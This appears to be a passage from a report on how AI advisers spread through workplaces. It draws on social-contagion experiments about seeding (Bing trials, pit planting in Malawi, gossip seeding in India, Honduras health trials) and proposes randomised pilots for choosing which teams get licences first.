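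The search experiment suggests that lack of trial can be a real obstacle for a decent product. Allcott and colleagues paid some Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose freely. A third of those who had switched stayed with Bing, and two-thirds of the people who stayed said it was better than they had expected. For some of these users, the researchers secretly reversed the order of Bing's results. People noticed and rated it lower, yet Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could be chance, though the true drop could have been as large as 9 points. If users of AI advisers behave similarly, an adviser could become less accurate without losing many of them.

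### After a publicised error

A widely reported error differs from a gradual decline because everyone hears of it at once. Suppose use in the firm of 1,000 has reached 70% when the adviser invents a court case and the newspapers report it. Some staff stop using it. The maker fixes the fault within a week, and everyone's threshold is the same as before. The final level of use depends on how many people kept using the adviser in the meantime.

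| Share of staff still using it after the error | Level at which use settles |
|---|---|
| 35% or more | 70% |
| 20% to just under 35% | 30% |
| Under 20% | 15% |

A brief scare can therefore permanently reduce use, even if the adviser is as good as ever and nobody thinks worse of it. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* describes the same dependence on past events, called hysteresis. In a simple contagion, use would recover. In the earlier example, where 10% of users quit each month, it would return to two-thirds of staff from almost any level. It would die out only if the error made people so much harder to persuade, or so much quicker to quit, that each user brought in fewer than one other. A firm could learn something about how its adviser spreads by checking whether use recovers fully after such a scare, although a lasting drop might also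 mean that people have changed their minds about the adviser's quality.

A collapse is welcome if the error shows that the adviser was never dependable. But errors become public only when someone detects them, which is much easier with a fact-checker than with a career adviser. Publicised errors will therefore tend to drive people away from the advisers whose answers are easiest to check, perhaps towards ones whose mistakes are just as common but harder to detect.

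## Who should receive a tool first

Whether an AI adviser reaches a critical mass can depend on who gets it first as well as on how many people do. A company with forty licences to give away could choose the recipients in several ways:

- draw names at random;
- pick well-connected people, meaning those with the most contacts or those whose contacts also have many contacts, which requires a map of who knows whom;
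- ask a few people which colleagues are good at spreading news, and pick those they name most often;
- draw names at random, ask each person to name a friend, and give the licences to the friends;
- pick connected groups, such as whole teams, so that the people around them see several users;
- skip the research and spend the money on more licences for random people.

Asking randomly chosen people to name a friend is an easy way to find well-connected people, because someone with many friends can be named by many people. Suppose Ana knows nine people who don't know one another. Choosing one of the ten at random selects Ana 10% of the time, but asking a randomly chosen person to name a friend in the group selects her 90% of the time.

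### Two seeds, together or apart

Suppose two people start using an AI adviser and each has ten contacts. If they have no contacts in common, 20 people see one user each, and if they share all ten, 10 people see two users each. Let r₁ be the share of people who adopt after seeing one user and r₂ the share who adopt after seeing two. The expected number of new users is 20r₁ in the first case and 10r₂ in the second, so choosing two people who share contacts produces more new users only if r₂ is more than twice r₁.

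In a simple contagion, a second contact less than doubles the chance of adoption, so the first users, or seeds, should not share contacts. This also holds under moderate reinforcement. Suppose one user persuades 30% of people and two persuade 55%, slightly more than the 51% expected from independent contacts. Two seeds with ten contacts each would then gain an average of 6 new users if their contacts are all different, but only 5.5 if they share all ten. If one user persuades more than half of people, reinforcement can't double that rate, because a rate can't exceed 100%.

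The coupon experiment is one of the few cases that pass this test. Having one friend who had used the coupon raised adoption by about 1 percentage point, and having two raised it by about 6. Two seeds would therefore gain 0.2 new users if placed apart and 0.6 if placed together. Allowing for the uncertainty in the second effect, the gain from placing them together is between about 0.36 and 0.84, still well above 0.2.

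These effects apply only to friends who used the coupon, and many seeds never use what they receive. If each seed has a chance a of using the tool, the expected number of new users with shared contacts is

10 × [2a(1 − a)r₁ + a²r₂].

The first term covers cases where only one seed uses the tool, and the second covers cases where both do. With the coupon's figures, shared contacts lose most of their advantage when seeds are unreliable.

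| Chance that each seed uses the tool | New users, seeds apart | New users, seeds together |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.020 | 0.024 |

Two acquaintances also seldom share all their contacts. Suppose pairs of seeds who always use the tool reach 1,000 people, of whom 22 know both seeds, the same proportion as in the coupon data. These seeds would gain 11.1 new users, compared with 10.2 for seeds who had as many contacts but none in common. If each seed had only a 10% chance of using the tool, the advantage from shared contacts would be less than 1%.

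Lee and colleagues therefore doubt that a campaign like theirs would gain from targeting pairs of friends. In their formula, the adoption that comes from people who see two users depends on the strength of reinforcement multiplied by the square of the seeds' own adoption rate. Doubling the share of seeds who use the product therefore has the same effect as quadrupling the reinforcement. A company has more control over the seeds' adoption rate, which it can raise, for instance, by training seeds properly or choosing people who want the tool. It can also choose seeds from the same office team, who share nearly all their contacts, unlike most pairs of phone contacts.

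### After the first round

Seeds who share contacts can gain more users in the first round but fewer in the end. Suppose a tool persuades 10% of people who see one user and 50% of people who see two, in a firm where each team has ten members besides any seeds. Two seeds in the same team persuade an average of five people in the first round, while two seeds in different teams persuade an average of two in total. But a seed alone in a team has a 65% chance of persuading at least one of ten colleagues, and the rest of the team then sees at least two users. If most of them then adopt the tool, two seeds in different teams win over an average of 1.3 teams, compared with at most one for two seeds in the same team.

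The doubling rule now applies to teams, so putting two seeds together is better than separating them only if a pair is more than twice as likely as a lone seed to get a team started. That is impossible if lone seeds succeed more than half the time. With the coupon's effects, a lone seed would gain at least one of ten contacts about 10% of the time and a pair about 46% of the time, so putting seeds together would still be better.

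Wan and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared neighbouring and scattered seeds in their model of reach and reinforcement. On clustered networks, scattered seeds did worse if a single user hardly ever persuaded anyone, because few people knew two seeds. Scattered seeds did better, even on clustered networks, if single users were more persuasive. On random networks, they had a slight advantage. The best place for a second seed depends mostly on how often a single user persuades someone, which a company can measure before it chooses a plan.

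### Pit planting in Malawi

*Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2021) reports the most direct test of seeding for complex contagion, a field experiment with Malawi's Ministry of Agriculture that promoted pit planting in 200 villages. Farmers who use this method sow maize in shallow pits that hold water. Almost nobody in the villages used it beforehand, and it raised the trained farmers' yields by an estimated 44%.

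The ministry's advisers trained two farmers in each village, and a lottery decided how each village's pair was chosen. In 50 villages, the advisers picked the pair as usual. In the other 150, the researchers mapped who talked to whom about farming and used simulations to pick the pair who would spread the method furthest. In 50 of these villages, they assumed that farmers need to know two informed people, which usually meant picking two central farmers. In another 50, they assumed that one is enough, which usually meant picking one central farmer and one nearer the edge of the network. In the last 50, they again assumed that farmers need two, but used the distance between homes instead of the map of who talked to whom.

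The table shows the results after three years in the 141 villages that the researchers followed for that long. It leaves out the trained farmers.

| Choice of the two seeds | Villages with at least one new adopter | Farmers using pit planting |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers' usual choice | 54% | 7.5% |
| Best pair if one contact is enough | 73% | 8.1% |
| Best pair if farmers need two contacts | 85% | 11.1% |
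| Best pair by distance between homes | 73% | 8.8% |

Villages with two central farmers as seeds were 30 percentage points more likely to have a new adopter than villages where the advisers chose the seeds, with a standard error of 10 points. This is good evidence that the choice of seeds matters. It is much weaker evidence that seeds should suit a complex contagion, because the gap between the two map-based methods could be due to chance (p = 0.24). The differences in the share of farmers using pit planting after three years could also all be due to chance.

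Beaman and colleagues also compared farmers who knew one or two of the trained people with farmers who knew neither. They controlled for whether a farmer knew people who would have been trained if the lottery had gone differently. Effects are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome | Knows one trained farmer | Knows two trained farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Has heard of pit planting, year 1 | 0.2 (2.4) | 8.4 (3.8) |
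| Knows how to do it, year 1 | 1.7 (1.6) | 6.2 (2.8) |
| Uses it, year 2 | 1.2 (1.5) | 3.9 (1.9) |

In every row, two trained contacts had more than twice the effect of one. But the researchers tested only whether two had more effect than one, which would also be true of a simple contagion. Two contacts clearly did more than one to make farmers aware of pit planting, but the difference in use could be due to chance (p = 0.16), and it was even smaller by the third year. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that reinforcement matters for learning about the method than for adopting it.

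The researchers also argue that a simple contagion would have left fewer villages without new adopters. When they simulated one, about 85% of the villages where advisers chose the seed farmers had a new adopter by the second year, compared with 42% in reality. However, the simulation assumed that one informed contact was always enough to persuade a farmer. If each contact had only a small chance of persuading someone, a simple contagion could also leave many villages with no new adopters. Beaman and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell complex contagion from other reasons why central seed farmers might help.

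Pit planting takes a lot of digging and shows its value only at harvest, so it is much harder to try than a free chatbot. It is more like relying on a forecaster, whose quality also takes a long time to judge. In the researchers' model, people need a larger number of informed contacts when each contact's experience is a less reliable guide to the benefits. One season's harvest or one correct forecast would be a less reliable guide of this kind.

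### Asking who spreads news

Mapping a network is expensive. By one estimate, surveying 120 Indian villages costs about $190,000 and takes more than eight months. Beaman and colleagues' simulations suggest that about seven short interviews in a village would achieve 84% to 90% of the gains from a full map.

It may be even easier to ask people who would be good at passing on news. Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues tested this in two Indian states in *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (2019). In Karnataka, they told three or five households in each of 213 villages that anyone who called a free number would win cash or a phone. A lottery decided whether each village's households were picked at random, belonged to respected elders, or had been named by other villagers as good at spreading news. Villages averaged 8.1 calls with randomly picked households, 6.9 with elders and 11.7 with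 the named spreaders.

A free call takes little trust or effort, so this experiment mainly measured who had heard the news. The second experiment, in 521 villages in Haryana, measured vaccinations. The researchers recruited six people in each village to remind others about monthly vaccination camps. With random recruits, an average of 18.1 children a month received at least one vaccine. With named spreaders the average was 23, or 27% more, although the paper's abstract gives the increase as 22%. With recruits whom others trusted, the average fell in between and did not differ clearly from either. According to J-PAL's *Using Social Networks to Spread Word-of-Mouth Information Campaigns in Rural India*, 78% to 83% of the people invited agreed, and those who agreed received two reminders a month. The maker of an AI adviser could not expect as much help from people who had merely accepted a free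 licence.

Vaccination is a change in behaviour, but parents may only have needed to learn when the camp was. The experiment therefore shows that named spreaders can increase uptake, but not that they persuade people who doubt a product. The Karnataka result is still a reason not to assume that respected people are the best seeds. A senior editor whom everybody admires, for example, may never mention which tools she uses.

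Two trials in Honduras tested whether starting with friends of randomly chosen people helps a behavior spread. In *Social Network Targeting to Maximise Population Behaviour Change* (2015), David Kim and colleagues measured whether households adopted vitamins and a treatment for drinking water. Starting with friends of random people spread the vitamins further than starting with random people, but it did not spread the water treatment further. Starting with the people who had the most connections did no better than starting with random people for either product.

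*Exploiting social influence to magnify population-level behaviour change* (Shakya, Stafford and colleagues, 2017) set out the plan for the second, larger trial. It covered 176 villages, where educators spent 22 months teaching selected households about the health of mothers and children, as *Social network structure and depression by gender in rural Honduras* describes. Edoardo Airoldi and Nicholas Christakis reported in 2024 that choosing friends of random people reduced the number of households they had to teach to reach a given level of uptake. Knowledge spread more easily than behaviour. If AI advisers are similar, a seeding plan could make a tool widely known while most people still don't use it.

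### A few more seeds

Careful targeting may not be worth its cost if a company can recruit more people instead. *Just a Few Seeds More* (Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi, 2018) compares the best possible set of seeds with a slightly larger random set. In its model, each informed person has one chance to tell each contact, and each attempt succeeds independently.

The simplest example is a network in which one central person knows everybody and the others know only that person. Each attempt to pass on the news succeeds half the time. If the central person is the only seed, about half the network hears the news. A single random seed will almost certainly be somebody else, who has only a 50% chance of telling the central person, so on average a quarter of the network hears. With five random seeds, there is a 97% chance that at least one tells the central person, and the expected reach is 97% of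 the best possible. Well-connected people are easy to reach because they have so many contacts.

Akbarpour and colleagues proved similar results for several kinds of large random network, even when comparing random seeding with a planner who knows in advance which conversations will succeed. In simulations based on Indian villages, 11 random seeds did nearly as well as 10 central ones. In Chinese farming villages, six random seeds nearly matched five central ones after only two rounds. The published version, *Just a Few Seeds More* (Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi, 2025), concludes that either a few more random seeds do better than the best targeting, or even the best targeting achieves only limited spread.

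The argument holds only if one contact is enough, conversations are frequent and the spread has plenty of time. *Seeding with Costly Network Information* (2019) adds that the result holds on average across random networks, and only when the news reaches a substantial share of people. The result therefore doesn't guarantee that random seeds will do well in a particular company.

The argument fails if people need several contacts, because random seeds rarely know the same people. Beaman and colleagues illustrate this with a network of eight farmers. If one informed contact is enough, 70% of the possible pairs of seeds inform everyone within two rounds. If farmers need two, 40% of the pairs inform nobody, and no pair informs more than half of the other six. *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (2017), by Matthew Jackson and Evan Storms, reports larger simulations of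 behaviour that depends on several contacts. Seeds chosen by a method that used the network's structure achieved about 80% of the best possible spread, while random seeds achieved about 50%.

The field experiments favour choosing seeds carefully, but less strongly than they seem to. In Karnataka, villages with five seeds did not make clearly more calls than villages with three, whereas named spreaders brought in 44% more calls than random households. Adding seeds there did not make up for choosing them less carefully. The Malawi results fit the case in which even good targeting achieves little, since only 11% of farmers in the best group of villages adopted pit planting. Akbarpour and colleagues made this point about an earlier version of the Malawi study. Beaman and colleagues would reply that a village with no adopters after three years will probably never have any, so even a small start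 is valuable.

Employers can avoid part of this dilemma because they already know who works together. They can give the tool to whole teams chosen at random, so people see several colleagues using it and the employer avoids paying to map the network.

### Seeds chosen by measured thresholds

Most seeding rules are based on how many people a seed knows, but not on how willing those people are to adopt. Tanase, Algesheimer and Mariani (2024), in *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions*, included both. They estimated thresholds from 296 people's choices between imaginary carbon capture policies and 300 people's choices between imaginary messaging apps, with the same method that Hitz and colleagues used to compare people with language models.

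Friends could make the difference in 61% of cases for the apps but only 20% for the policies, because most people would support or reject a policy whatever their peers thought. A seeding plan that relies on social influence can therefore change far fewer decisions for some kinds of choice than for others. No comparable figures seem to exist for AI advisers.

Tanase and colleagues then gave the measured thresholds to simulated people in real networks of school friends and compared ways of choosing seeds. They scored each method by the number of adopters minus the cost of recruiting the seeds. If reluctant people cost more to recruit but popular people didn't, the best seed was the person with the most easily persuaded contacts. If popular people cost more, the best method was to choose people from whom the product could spread through chains of overlapping contacts, given everyone's measured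 threshold. Without the measured thresholds, that method sometimes did no better than choosing seeds at random, and most methods that chose people only for their popularity did worse than random.

These choices had no consequences for the participants, and the spread was only simulated. Even so, the results suggest that people introducing an AI adviser should consider those around a potential seed before the seed. An ordinary analyst whose six closest colleagues are all curious about forecasting may be a better choice than a famous analyst whose colleagues aren't.

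Other simulations also give reason not to rely on the best-connected people. In *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion*, Tschofenig and Guilbeault (2025) found that the more of their contacts people need to see adopt a behaviour before they adopt it themselves, the more it tends to flow from the edge of a network towards its best-connected members. The Malawi results favour central seeds, but the ministry there trained two of them in the same village, which differs from giving a tool to a lone executive with hundreds of contacts.

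### Four plans for an AI adviser

No study seems to have compared these strategies for an AI adviser, so the case for each one depends on assumptions about people's adoption thresholds.

Giving a fact-checker to a whole newsroom, or a forecaster to a whole team of analysts, makes most sense if people usually wait until two or more colleagues use a tool before adopting it, and lone users hardly ever persuade anyone. Team members can then support one another from the first day. If this approach fails, the likely reason is that each outsider knows only one or two members, so the tool never spreads beyond the team. The maker can reduce this risk by choosing teams that work closely with others, such as a research desk that deals with every reporter. In an inexpensive pilot, a publisher could give licences to one reporter in some randomly chosen newsrooms and four in others, offer free licences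 to anyone else who asked, and count how many of those people still used the tool three months later.

Recruiting one respected person in each of many organisations reaches more places with the same number of licences. This works only if one user can start adoption in most organisations, either because many people have low thresholds or because colleagues give one respected user as much weight as several ordinary ones. If neither is true, the maker will have forty isolated users, some of whom will lose interest. Paying them could keep them using the tool, but colleagues who knew about the payment would learn little from their example. To test the plan, the maker could recruit a respected person in every organisation and, in a randomly chosen half, also recruit two of that person's close colleagues. It should also ask staff who is good at spreading news, since the Indian results suggest that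 these people may not be the ones with the highest status.

A broad free release works only if many people will start using the tool after seeing one other person use it, or none. The spread of general chatbots suggests that there are plenty of such people for a tool that is easy to try, and the maker doesn't have to identify them in advance. But most early users may be the only ones in their workplace, and if they need colleagues' support to keep using the tool, millions of sign-ups could produce few regular users. The maker could test this by admitting people from a waiting list in random order and checking whether those who have three colleagues using the tool when they get access are more likely to keep using it than those who have one. It should compare people with the same number of colleagues who signed up for the list, because otherwise a difference in retention could reflect how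 keen their workplaces already were.

Turning an adviser on by default in a platform or workplace program exposes people to it whatever their thresholds are, but this leads to further adoption only if people count colleagues who never chose the tool as adopters. The likely failure is that recorded usage is high but few people rely on the adviser. A default is also the riskiest plan if the adviser is poor, because people no longer decide whether to try it. An employer could pilot a default by turning the adviser on for one randomly chosen member of some teams and for half the members of others, while everyone else could turn it on themselves. After two months, the employer could remove the default in a random half of the teams and see who turns the adviser back on and still uses it a month later.

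A broad release seems the best way to start with a free fact-checker that anybody can try in a minute. The maker can then reinforce its use by offering training to teams where two or three people have begun using it. If several people have to agree before anyone acts on a forecasting tool's answers, starting with a whole team is more promising, even if the tool spreads more slowly to other teams.

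### A pilot that could decide between them

Whether to concentrate or scatter licences depends largely on whether two users in a team win over more than twice as many colleagues as one. A maker could test this in 300 teams that don't yet use its adviser, each with at least eight members. It would give no licences in 100 randomly chosen teams, one in another 100 and two in the rest, picking recipients at random from the people who want one. Everyone else could get a free licence on request. In each team, the maker would follow six people who did not receive a licence at the start.

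The count should include only people who begin using the adviser in the first month and still use it every week in the fourth. The one-month limit matters because new users will soon influence their colleagues, so a team that began with one user may then have three.

Suppose 5% of people meet this standard in teams with no licences and 10% in teams with one. If contacts act independently, 14.7% should meet it in teams with two. If that figure were above 15%, two licences would gain more users in the same team than in separate teams. If the true figure were 25%, this pilot would have about an 80% chance of showing reinforcement, assuming that members of the same team are moderately alike (a correlation of 0.1). If it were 20%, the chance would be only about 30%. A company with 60 teams would learn little by itself, but several companies could pool their results.

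The lottery has to determine how many seeds each team gets. *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks* (2018) describes earlier research in which villages had more adoption if their seeds' contacts were closely connected. Because nobody had randomised the seeding strategy, those villages could also have differed in other ways. Similarly, if an employer gave two licences to its keenest teams, those teams might adopt the tool more because they were keen, not because they had a second licence.

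Two cheap additions would make the pilot more useful. In half of the teams with one licence, the maker could send everyone an extra reminder about the tool. If reminders worked as well as a second user, they would be the cheaper option. The maker should also have experts check a sample of the answers that people acted on, because an adviser that flatters its users could retain more of them than an accurate one.
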